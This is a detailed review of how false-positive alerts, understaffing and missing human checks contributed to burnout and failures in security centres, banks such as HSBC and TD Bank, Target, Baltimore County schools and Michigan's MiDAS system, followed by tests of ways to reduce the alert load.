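Workload did not clearly explain who wanted to leave. Seven of the 12 epidemiologists who made two or three field visits a week planned to leave early, compared with two of the five who made fewer, but that difference could easily be chance. Those who received the most calls were, if anything, less likely to plan to leave, and the three whose answers indicated they were overworked all planned to stay. But the study was so small that it had only a 7% chance of detecting a real effect, so it can't rule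 out workload as a cause.

The clearest difference was between doctors recruited from the military and civilian doctors. Eight of the ten military doctors planned to leave early, compared with one of the seven civilians. Ryu suggests that military doctors, who must complete compulsory service, may prefer to treat patients.

Actual departures did not match stated plans. Among epidemiologists in the 2016–2017 cohort, turnover was 45% for civilians and 37% for military recruits. The figures for plans and departures cover different periods, but they suggest that asking people whether they plan to leave may be a poor way to predict who will.

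### What security analysts say about false positives

The 99% in the title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues is the estimate of one lead analyst at a British company that monitors other organisations' networks. The study's 21 interviewees worked at seven security centres, five in the United Kingdom, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Estimates varied widely among practitioners who answered the researchers' separate survey. One said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

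Fourteen of the 20 people surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors produced an overwhelming number of alerts. But only six thought that current detectors were inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed. These answers are compatible if many of the alerts were benign triggers, because an analyst can have too many alerts to check and still think that the detector works as intended.

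Analysts also lost trust in alerts that came without a clear explanation. One incident responder complained about commercial detectors that gave a one-sentence description and hid the underlying rule. The analyst had to work out why the alert had appeared before deciding whether it mattered. Better explanations could reduce this work even if the number of false positives stayed the same.

Some analysts forward doubtful alerts because customers pressure them. Four interviewees described a need to report anything suspicious, to avoid looking incompetent or because a mistake could lead to fines. This pressure is much like the incentive to over-report gunshots or abuse material, except that here a human investigator adds to someone else's queue.

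*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019) reports the earlier interviews, in which false positives did not trouble security staff. Neither that study nor the one by Alahmadi and colleagues measured whether analysts who handled more false positives were more likely to burn out or leave.

### How boredom can lead to burnout

The most detailed account of burnout comes from researchers who worked as analysts themselves. For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues studied a company's security centre for six months, then tested their explanation against field notes from a university's centre. Their wider project covered five centres over four years. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes how an anthropologist trained five students with computer science backgrounds, who then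 took jobs in security centres.

The researchers expected urgent investigations and creative teamwork, but mostly found boredom. Their first fieldworker burned out within a few weeks. The job was to trace malware incidents by searching through 70 gigabytes of log data a day. There were at least 15 incidents a day, and each took about ten minutes.

That is only two or three hours of work, so the number of alerts probably did not overwhelm the fieldworker. The main task was to find out when and where each incident had happened, not to weed out false positives, and it took close attention but no creativity. Repetitive work can evidently exhaust people even when the alerts are real and there is time to check them.

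The researchers explain burnout as a cycle:

1. Managers don't trust an inexperienced analyst with access to sensitive systems.
2. Without that access, the analyst has to follow a script and pass difficult cases to someone else.
3. The analyst rarely deals with anything unfamiliar and so learns little.
4. Managers still see an inexperienced analyst and continue to withhold access.

Performance targets can keep this cycle going. Managers have to justify the centre's budget, so they count how many cases each analyst closes. An analyst who spends an afternoon on one puzzling case may look less productive than a colleague who closes 20 easy ones.

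In one centre, the researchers built a tool that collected the information for each malware incident, which cut the time this took from ten minutes to ten seconds. They say this relieved the analyst's frustration, although it did not reduce the number of incidents. If so, tedium was a more important cause of the frustration than volume. However, they did not report measurements of burnout before and after the change.

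Fieldwork has an advantage over interviews here because the researchers saw and did the work, so they didn't have to rely on analysts' memories. But students who had taken the job for research may have found it duller than career analysts do. The team also did not compare centres that differed in autonomy but had similar pay, shifts and alerts, so its cycle is a plausible but untested explanation.

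### Do false positives make people leave?

Security Magazine reports that 62% of respondents to the *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report* said alert fatigue had contributed to turnover. But "contributed" could mean that it was the main reason someone left or one complaint among many, and respondents may not know why their former colleagues resigned.

Other surveys find widespread unhappiness but don't isolate its cause. Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* (2022) describes a poll of 468 analysts at organisations with at least 500 employees. Nearly 65% said they were likely to change jobs within a year, nearly 70% said their teams were understaffed, and 60% said their workload had increased over the past year. The poll came from Tines, which sells software for automating security work and so benefits if employers believe analysts are overworked.

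Cyentia's *Voice of the Analyst Study*, carried out with the security company Respond Software, surveyed 160 analysts and managers. Of these, 45% said the job did not match their expectations, and 30% did not feel respected by colleagues outside the security centre. A quarter were dissatisfied, and dissatisfaction was more common among experienced analysts, who are the hardest to replace. More than half of respondents came from teams in which everyone took part, which makes it less likely that only the unhappiest people answered.

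*A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025), based on an expert workshop, cites an estimate that nearly 46% of cybersecurity leaders are considering leaving their roles. This estimate may not apply to the analysts who check alerts, since leaders may have quite different reasons for leaving, such as responsibility for a major breach.

Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, combined answers from 35 people with data on their digital activity. They linked burnout to workload, changing priorities, a lack of clear goals and feedback, and too little recognition. Reducing false positives could ease the workload, but it would not give staff clearer goals.

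Pay and job security also affect turnover. Technology companies hire away NCMEC's analysts with higher salaries, and the short contracts in the Philippines would have ended whether or not the alerts were accurate. The surveys contain less information about shift work. The effects of night shifts could easily be confused with alert fatigue, since a centre that receives alerts around the clock may have both more false positives and more people working at night.

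The evidence suggests that false positives make the job more repetitive and that repetitive work with little autonomy wears people out. It does not show whether false positives drive away more people than low pay, night shifts or strict procedures do. Researchers could follow teams whose detectors became more precise while pay and shifts stayed the same, and count how many people left. This would also help test the payment company's cycle of overload and departures.

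### Who is missing from the interviews

Surveys of current staff often miss the people who could best explain why staff leave. Ryu surveyed only epidemiologists who were still in the job, and the industry surveys likewise asked people still working in security. If the unhappiest people leave first, these surveys will understate how bad conditions were. Exit interviews could help, though people who need a reference may not be candid.

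The busiest investigators are hard to recruit for interviews. For *Using the WHO building blocks to examine cross-border public health surveillance* (2025), Buback, Martin and colleagues invited 60 people in the Middle East and North Africa to an interview, and 28 agreed. Some of the others said they had too much work. In Indonesia, few epidemiologists could join the discussions because many were busy tracing people exposed to COVID-19.

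Employers sometimes influence who takes part. Alahmadi and colleagues reached analysts through senior staff, and some organisations asked to see the survey questions before passing them on. In the Philippines, the evaluation team included staff from the national bureau that ran several of the systems. Local staff still complained about poor feedback from the national level but may have held back other criticisms.

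Interviews are most useful for learning how an alert goes wrong. Alert logs would not show that a network was quiet because it was Friday, or that a Kenyan coordinator had no fuel. Interviews are less reliable for estimating how often such things happen, because people remember unusual or annoying cases more easily than routine ones.

Some of what analysts say matches the records. The Illinois data that Yang and colleagues analysed support the claim that almost no alerts come from successful attacks and that benign triggers are very common. The evidence on experience is more mixed. Interviewees stress how much an experienced investigator knows. However, first-year nurses in Philadelphia answered alerts faster than their senior colleagues, although speed is only part of good verification.

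In interviews in Kenya, 30 of the 32 facility heads and all 11 coordinators wanted the government to expand the text-message system. In the accompanying trial, facilities with the system reported 25 of 130 cases that required immediate notification (19%), compared with one of 39 (3%) at facilities without it. The trial records also showed a large benefit, but health workers who had the system still failed to report 105 cases.

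## Inquiries into cases where checking failed or was removed

After a serious failure, regulators and legislators can obtain budgets, memos and staffing plans that researchers rarely see. These records help explain what went wrong with alerts at two banks, a retailer, a school district and a state benefits agency. False positives contributed to some of these failures, but none of the records shows that they overwhelmed an adequately staffed team.

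### HSBC's four reviewers

HSBC Bank USA monitored wire transfers with software that raised alerts based mainly on the size of the transfer and the customer's type and location. In March 2008 an internal review found that only four employees were checking the 13,000 to 15,000 alerts the software raised each month. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate when it settled a criminal case.

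Each employee therefore received about 3,500 alerts a month. Working on alerts six hours a day, 21 days a month, each would have had just over two minutes per alert. At ten minutes an alert, the four employees could have checked about 3,000 a month, or roughly a fifth of the total.

The bank's staff kept up partly by not checking alerts properly. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, found in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) that staff often cleared alerts without adequate review and that thousands of others waited in a backlog. In 2008 the bank also cleared more than 4,000 alerts at once by lowering a country's risk rating from "cautionary" to "medium". Under its rules, most transfers from medium-risk countries were exempt from review, so nobody had to check these alerts any more.

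Reviewers later re-examined thousands of backlogged or cleared alerts. This led the bank to file hundreds of suspicious activity reports more than a year after the transactions, which totalled billions of dollars. The alerts were clearly not all false positives, although a suspicious activity report does not prove a crime and one report can cover several alerts.

The bank chose to leave its anti-money-laundering department short of staff. By 2007 the department had fewer people than the bank's own plans required, and senior executives then told it to freeze staffing to cut costs and raise the return on equity. The department stopped replacing people who left. When its director left, the head of compliance took over the job on top of her own.

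Most transfers could not trigger an alert. From 2006 to 2009 the bank knowingly set its thresholds so that the software ignored customers in standard-risk and medium-risk countries unless the bank had classed them as high risk for another reason. This excluded more than $200 trillion of the roughly $300 trillion it processed. Until May 2009 Mexico was in the lowest risk category, although the US State Department had been warning about money laundering there since 2000. The software therefore ignored 316,000 transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate, worth more than $670 billion.

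Monitoring these transfers would have required far more staff. The bank excluded over two-thirds of its transfers. If those transfers had raised alerts at the same rate as the rest, the queue would have at least tripled, to about 42,000 alerts a month. Checking that many at ten minutes each would take about 56 people. The real number might have been lower, because many of the excluded countries presumably carried less risk. But the bank had frozen hiring with four reviewers, who could not have handled even a small part of the increase.

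The bank's banknotes business, which traded physical cash around the world, had even less protection. It had no monitoring software, and one or two compliance officers had to review the transactions of 500 to 600 customers by hand. In July 2006 the business stopped its regular monthly monitoring of other HSBC companies. By the end of 2008 it had bought more than $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico.

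Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa Cartel, laundered at least $881 million through HSBC Bank USA. The Justice Department attributed this to a combination of failures, including the excluded transfers, the unmonitored cash and the lack of staff. Some of the money may never have triggered an alert, so the backlog may not account for the whole sum.

HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle the case, and prosecutors charged none of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. By the time of the settlement, about 430 employees were reviewing wire alerts, more than a hundred times as many as in 2008.

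### TD Bank's flat budget

In October 2024 TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US authorities (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Its executives had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from one year to the next. This applied to the budget for preventing money laundering even as the bank grew.

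FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how this affected the unit investigating alerts. From 2016 to 2019 the unit had large backlogs, and reports to the bank's directors regularly marked its status as "red". In 2016 the head of the unit told senior managers that it was more than a dozen full-time employees short, but recommended extending temporary workers' contracts and reconsidering permanent hiring later. The following year the same manager asked for money for overtime.

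This manager was later promoted to run the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. At times, both the person in that job and the global head of anti-money-laundering work listed keeping to the flat budget as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. The people best placed to ask for more investigators therefore had a reason not to. In 2022 staff numbers fell below their 2020 level while alerts continued to rise. The bank nearly doubled its staff only after investigations had begun, in the six months to May 2024.

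TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's order. Some of the staffing history is therefore FinCEN's account, though much of it draws on the bank's own presentations and memos.

Like HSBC, TD Bank left most of its business unmonitored. Its software ignored most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, an electronic network that carries many wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, these and other exclusions covered 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, and postponed or cancelled improvements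 to save money.

A flat budget makes such gaps attractive, because each new scenario costs money to build and its alerts cost money to check. Gaps are also easier to overlook than backlogs. The directors could see a red marker when alerts piled up, but cheques that the software never scanned produced no alerts.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. At least one of the schemes involved five bank employees, according to Attorney General Merrick Garland's remarks in Rev's transcript, *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*. FinCEN describes an investment fraud that sent more than $300 million through the bank in over 3,000 transactions between 2018 and 2023. The bank began reporting it only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and its early reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. Nearly half of the transactions involved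 cheques, which the bank was not properly monitoring. More investigators would have shortened the queue but could not have checked alerts that the software never raised.

### Target's unanswered alerts

At Target, an American department store chain, security software raised alerts before thieves had sent any stolen card data out of the company. The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and experts' analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination, so many details are second-hand.

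The thieves stole a password from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing and managing projects. From there they reached the checkout terminals and installed software that copied customers' card details. They had infected most of the terminals by 30 November 2013. On the same day, they installed programs on a Target server to send the data out, and updated them twice around midnight on 2 December.

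Target's FireEye intrusion detector reportedly raised an urgent alert each time the malware was installed. Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. Target's security team did not act on the alerts. The thieves began extracting data on 2 December and continued for about two weeks. Target said it did not know about the theft until the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. The thieves took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

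Why the team did nothing is less clear. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. But their report does not give the number of alerts or of people who checked them. Fatigue, a poor description and a failure to pass the message on would each fit the known facts.

False positives probably also contributed to Target's decision to switch off the FireEye function that automatically deleted suspected malware. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) cites two experts who told Reuters that most FireEye customers did the same. The function sometimes mistook harmless files for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. Switching it off was a reasonable precaution, but it left Target dependent on someone reading the alert.

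The same article describes a clearer example of staff dismissing real alerts. Thieves who broke into Neiman Marcus, another American retailer, set off almost 60,000 alerts, which staff ignored because they believed the alerts were false positives. This may have been a cry-wolf effect, but bad alert descriptions or poor training could also explain it. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many false alerts the staff had already seen.

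### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Investigators in Baltimore County, Maryland, checked a false alert promptly and correctly, but armed police still handcuffed a 16-year-old. The county's public schools use software from Omnilert to look for guns in images from 7,000 cameras. The Baltimore Banner reports that the software's alerts go to principals and safety assistants as well as to the district's central security staff.

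On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software mistook the crisp packet for a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
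| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The three people who cancelled the alert were the school district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a safe schools facilitator from the county police department. Under the district's procedure, a cancelled alert should lead to no further action.

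The principal did not know about the cancellation, according to Particle.news' *Baltimore County Leaders Call for Review After AI Gun Alert*. The district says that other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". If the principal was among them, the principal may have received the cancellation but not read it. The principal may have trusted the software too much (automation bias), or may have decided that calling was safer.

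By the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car, searched him and sat him on the kerb, but found only the crisp packet.

This failure occurred because the alert went to people who had no role in checking it but could still call the police. Workload does not explain it, since three reviewers dealt with the alert within two minutes. The principal called eleven minutes after the cancellation, and an officer arrived six minutes later. A phone call from any reviewer to the principal could have stopped the response, as could a rule that only reviewers may report an alert to the police.

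The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the software, and both the district and Omnilert said it had worked as intended. Their claim is reasonable if the software's job is to flag possible guns for a person to check, but the whole system includes what people do after the check. About a week later, the district announced new training for staff.

Allen is Black, and his family and others suspected racial bias. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the software had not discriminated by colour, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district said the inspector's report confirmed its account of the evening, The Baltimore Banner reports.

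### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan removed the human check for thousands of people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify suspected fraud and set penalties. In many cases MiDAS also determined guilt, and no employee reviewed the decision before it took effect. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to find fraud "without human oversight".

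Michigan's unemployment agency had been struggling with its workload and had been criticized for catching too little fraud. Michigan Public (2011) describes a state audit of how the agency coped during the recession, when the state's unemployment rate rose above 14%. Auditors estimated that overpayments and undetected fraud had cost $260 million. An automated system offered a way to catch more fraud without adding to the work of checking.

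Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong in the cases the state reviewed. The computer had decided those cases by itself. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 of them in 2016 and then began on roughly 28,000 others, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 93% therefore may not hold for every case that MiDAS flagged. About 40,000 people had cases under review, a figure that news reports often give as the number of people the state falsely accused.

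Even so, a 93% error rate among 20,000 decisions means that at least 18,600 were wrong. The invented payment company's alerts are wrong even more often, but an investigator looks at an alert before anyone stops a payment. A program whose flags are right 7% of the time can be useful for deciding which claims to examine, but Michigan treated the flags themselves as decisions.

Michigan could have checked MiDAS's findings first without an enormous staff. The system flagged about 2,400 cases a month. If each case took an hour, about 19 investigators could have handled them all, and if each took three hours, just under 60. The state eventually had to do this work anyway, after the findings had already had consequences. Amazon similarly had people look at its million reports only after sending them.

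In the meantime, accused people had to appeal to get their cases checked. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not given people adequate notice in 2014, so some could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Officials upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal. That figure alone would be weak evidence about the system's accuracy, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. However, the later review did not depend on who appealed, and it found nearly the same error rate.

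Many people had to pay back benefits they were entitled to. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

Bringing people back into the process led to a backlog during the pandemic. The agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. About 800,000 cases were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of them. A person wrongly flagged in 2014 could receive a false fraud finding, while one wrongly flagged in 2021 could wait many months in the backlog for money.

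### How far false positives were to blame

One way to compare the cases is to ask what would have happened if each detector had produced half as many false positives.

| Case | Main failure | Likely effect of halving false positives |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Hiring freeze; most transfers excluded | Smaller backlog, but still too much for four people |
| TD Bank | Flat budget; most payments excluded | Smaller backlog, with no effect on unmonitored payments |
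| Target | Staff did not act on alerts, for unknown reasons | Might have made the real alerts more noticeable |
| Baltimore County | Principal reported a cancelled alert | Fewer chances for the same mistake |
| Michigan | No human check before a finding | Roughly half as many people wrongly accused |

Michigan is the clearest case of harm from false positives, but nobody was checking them, so they did not overwhelm investigators. Even if the number of alerts at HSBC had been halved to 7,000, four people spending ten minutes on each would have checked fewer than half of them.

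However, whether a bank has too many false positives or too few staff is partly a matter of description. A bank can reach 400% utilisation by raising too many alerts or by employing too few people. American law requires banks to employ enough qualified staff, so FinCEN naturally describes a backlog as understaffing, while a bank manager might blame the software for the same backlog. To separate the two explanations, an inquiry would have to establish how precise the alerts were and how many people a careful bank would employ to check them.

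The bank cases at least provide good evidence about incentives. Executives saved money immediately by leaving posts empty, while the harm from laundering fell mostly on people outside the bank. Penalties came years later and might never have come at all. A more precise detector might therefore not have improved checking, because managers could have responded to a shorter queue of alerts by cutting more staff.

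### Why hindsight makes alerts look obvious

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often ignored alerts cause harm. Suppose 800 of 1,000 retailers routinely leave alerts unread and the other 200 read every one. If 1% of each group suffers a serious breach, there will be eight breaches in the first group and two in the second. Someone who studied only those ten breaches would find unread alerts in 80% of them and might wrongly conclude that ignoring alerts raised the risk, which was 1% in both groups.

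The same selection leaves out many failures of the opposite kind. If an investigator spends a month on false positives and a real case elsewhere in the organisation goes unnoticed, there may be no disaster that anyone can trace to the alerts. The incident in Baltimore County became public because police pointed guns at a teenager. If an officer had found an empty car park instead, the same mix-up would probably have gone unreported.

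Hindsight also makes the real alert easier to find. After a breach, investigators know which server the thieves used and can search the log for it, whereas staff at the time see the alert among all the others. Suppose a team gets 10,000 alerts a month with the same generic name and one of them is real. Checking that one would have taken ten minutes and might have prevented the breach, but nothing distinguished it from the rest, so the team would have had to check all 10,000. That would have taken about 13 people working full time.

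Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, made a similar point when he told the Senate committee that the company was asking hard questions about its staff's judgments "with the benefit of hindsight and new information", according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014). Mulligan had an obvious interest in having Target judged leniently, and its alerts may have been easier to pick out than those in the example. The detector marked them as urgent, they recurred over several days, and a second company's product had flagged the same server. The Senate staff did not report how many other servers had a similar record that week, which we would need to know to judge whether someone should have noticed this one.

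It is harder for the banks to argue that their failures were clear only in hindsight. HSBC's own review described the monitoring of wire transfers as "behind the times" and short of resources in March 2008, more than four years before the settlement. In 2016, TD Bank's investigations unit reported that it was short of staff. These warnings concerned the whole queue, so managers could know that many alerts were going unchecked without knowing which ones were real.

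Routine inspections avoid some of the selection problem because they take place whether or not there has been a disaster. HSBC's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, sent the bank's directors 83 formal warnings about its money-laundering controls between 2005 and 2009. It did not order the bank to stop the violations until October 2010.

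## Tests of ways to reduce the load

The largest documented cut in alerts came from a police rule against answering burglar alarms until someone else has confirmed a break-in. Hospitals have reduced alerts by changing the settings on bedside monitors, and researchers have tested software that ranks security alerts or checks them before an analyst does. These studies usually measured the drop in alerts much more carefully than the number of real cases missed as a result.

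### Proof before police respond

Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020) report in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* that between 94% and 99% of American police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms. On 1 December 2000, Salt Lake City, Utah, introduced a policy called verified response. When an alarm goes off, someone other than the police must check the building first, usually a private guard who charges about $35 a visit. Police come only if that person sees signs of a break-in, but they then treat the call as top priority. Before the policy, alarm calls had low priority and police took an average of 40 minutes to arrive. Officers still answer panic and robbery alarms directly, because a person sets those off.

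The table combines counts from the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* with later figures and response times from Blackstone and colleagues.

| Year | Police responses to alarms | Burglaries | Dispatch to arrival, top-priority calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 2,244 | 9 min 2 s |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 2,169 | 12 min 4 s |
| 2001 | 898 | 2,209 | 11 min 12 s |
| 2002 | 803 | 2,512 | 5 min 32 s |
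| 2003 | 658 | 2,350 | 4 min 5 s |
| 2005 | 577 | 2,172 | 4 min 10 s |

Responses to alarms fell by 90% in a year. The department calculated that this freed 8,482 officer-hours, or about an hour for each response avoided. That may be an overestimate, because Blackstone and colleagues describe the usual American response as two officers for 20 minutes. At that rate, the total would be about 5,700 hours.

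The number of valid alarms that police answered also fell, from 64 to five. Officers may have missed about 59 burglaries in progress, or police may have logged a guard's call about a broken window as a burglary instead of an alarm. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. Most burglary victims discover the crime themselves, so an unanswered alarm usually only delays the report. The main loss is the chance to catch the burglar on the spot, and that chance was small. Blackstone and colleagues cite a study of California cities in which 16,000 alarm responses led to eight arrests.

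The effect on other police work is less clear than the drop in alarm responses. Response times for top-priority calls fell by less than a minute in 2001, when alarm responses dropped sharply, and by almost six minutes in 2002, when alarm responses barely changed. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adapt. Road improvements may also have helped, although the number of patrol officers was falling. Phil Schaenman, who co-wrote an earlier evaluation, is quoted in Governing as saying that a control group seemed unnecessary given the "giant before-and-after effects". That is reasonable for the number of alarm responses, which police control directly, but not for response times or burglaries.

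Blackstone and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate the effect on burglary, comparing Salt Lake City with a weighted average of other cities, chosen to resemble it before the change. Through 2016, the city had about 560 fewer burglaries a year than the comparison predicted, equal to 26% of its total in 2000. But Evansville, Stockton and Orlando made up 92% of the comparison, and the researchers had only three years of data from before the change to match. If burglary rose in one of those cities for local reasons, verified response would look more effective than it was. The researchers do not claim that the policy caused the reduction.

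The evidence that it increased crime is also weak. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, a critic's column, argues that crime jumped after the change, but its own figures show 2% more property crimes in 2005 than in 2000 and slightly fewer violent crimes. Property crime was falling nationally, which supports the critic's argument, but only about one in seven of the city's property crimes was a burglary, and the number of burglaries was almost the same in both years.

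Other cities had mixed results. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* puts the typical reduction in alarm calls at around 90%. Blackstone and colleagues collected figures showing that false alarms reported to police fell by 97% over two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, which rarely fined anyone and let officers answer unverified alarms when they had time.

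The alarm industry mainly objects that people less well protected than police end up checking the alarms. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Why SIAC Says Verified Response Is a Dangerous Experiment* (2025), Steve Keefer of the Security Industry Alarm Coalition writes that owners often go themselves instead of paying for a guard. A burglar badly beat two business owners who did so in Dallas, which later repealed its policy. Estimates of police time saved leave out this risk and the time that guards and owners spend.

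Keefer prefers registration and rising fines for repeat offenders, which he says cut false dispatches by half or more. Los Angeles halved its alarm calls with higher fines and suspensions of service, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that early reductions from such rules generally fade. Requiring alarm companies to phone two numbers before calling the police cuts calls by 25% to 40%. Detroit's calls fell by nearly 35%, according to Police Magazine. The industry also has sales to protect. Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62% from the five years before the change to the five years after it.

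Seattle adopted verified response in October 2024. Of about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, fewer than 4% had led to an arrest or a crime report, KIRO 7 reports. Under the rule, described in the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*, an alarm company can offer video, audio or an eyewitness as evidence. Audio is a poor filter, since police reviews in London and three American areas found that 80% to 96% of alarms checked by audio were still false. Crime in Seattle fell by 18% in 2025, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026), but that figure covers all crime and has no comparison city, so it is very weak evidence about the alarm policy.

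### Changing the settings on bedside monitors

A bedside monitor raises an alert when a reading crosses a limit. Staff can widen the limit or add a delay, so that the reading must stay past the limit for some seconds before the alert sounds. A delay prevents alerts for brief dips but makes every real alert late by the same amount. With a wider limit, some moderately ill patients trigger no alert.

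In the Kenyan newborn unit, a 30-second delay would have removed nearly all of the alerts that lasted 30 seconds or less, which made up 87% of the total. That delay is short compared with the ten minutes or more that nurses in Philadelphia took to answer half of their alerts, but it could be too long for a baby who has stopped breathing.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes the most encouraging trial of wider limits, by Clemenson and Tellson. They adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15%, and alerts that needed no action fell by 43% without compromising patient safety. However, they did not assign patients at random. Harm from a missed alert is also probably rare, so a small study could miss it. If a new setting harmed one patient in 200, there would be about a 60% chance that nobody in a study of 100 patients was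 harmed.

Looser alarm limits and short delays could remove many of a surgical ward's alerts, but it is hard to judge whether these changes are safe. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 88% would remove up to 30% of low-oxygen alerts, and that adding a ten-second delay as well would remove up to 55%. For slow heartbeats, lowering the limit from 40 to 35 beats a minute with the same delay would remove up to 97% of alerts. But anaesthesiologists in a survey the paper cites put a reasonable limit at 48 beats on average, which is higher than even the ward's existing limit of 40.

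Fewer alerts may not be enough to cure alert fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed the default settings of heart monitors in an intensive care unit and trained the nurses, but concluded that this did not reduce fatigue enough. Settings tailored to each patient might work better, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, point out that nurses may not adjust settings because they are busy and already tired of alerts.

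Few programmes measured harm to patients. One that did, *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, studied surgical patients before and after anaesthesia staff adopted new alarm practices. Adverse outcomes connected with monitor threshold settings fell from 25 to 14, and those connected with staff's awareness of monitor alerts fell from 23 to 11. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the department could explain some of the decline. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* recorded how much of the time babies' oxygen stayed in the target range while its team changed oxygen alarm limits and delays in steps. This measure would have revealed a setting that silenced the monitor while babies got worse.

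*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence on whether interventions helped staff watch patients better or whether improvements lasted. Controlled studies can have the same gap. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) compared an intervention group of 62 nurses with a control group of 53, but was designed to measure the nurses' alarm handling and fatigue.

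### Adding up weak signals

Security teams can keep every alert but change the order in which people read them. In risk-based alerting, software scores each alert based partly on what else has happened to the same person or machine. A PDF reader crash, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but if all three occur on one computer in a day, an intruder may have infected it and started copying files.

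Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test. They scored each alert using a weighted average of five features: the severity assigned by the rule's author, the number of alerts on the same machine within about a minute, the number of different kinds of alert within about an hour, how rare the alert was, and how irregular its timing was. For each of their eight datasets, they averaged the best weights from the other seven, so that no dataset influenced its own weights.

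The combined score had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone and 0.5 for guessing. The number of different kinds of alert was the best single feature. Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance on average.

In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. An analyst who read only the top 10% would have seen 43 of the real alerts if the queue was ranked by the combined score, and about 29 if it was ranked by severity. With the combined score, about 4.7% of the alerts the analyst read would have been real, which is about ten times the rate in the whole queue but still low enough for the cry-wolf and prevalence effects to matter.

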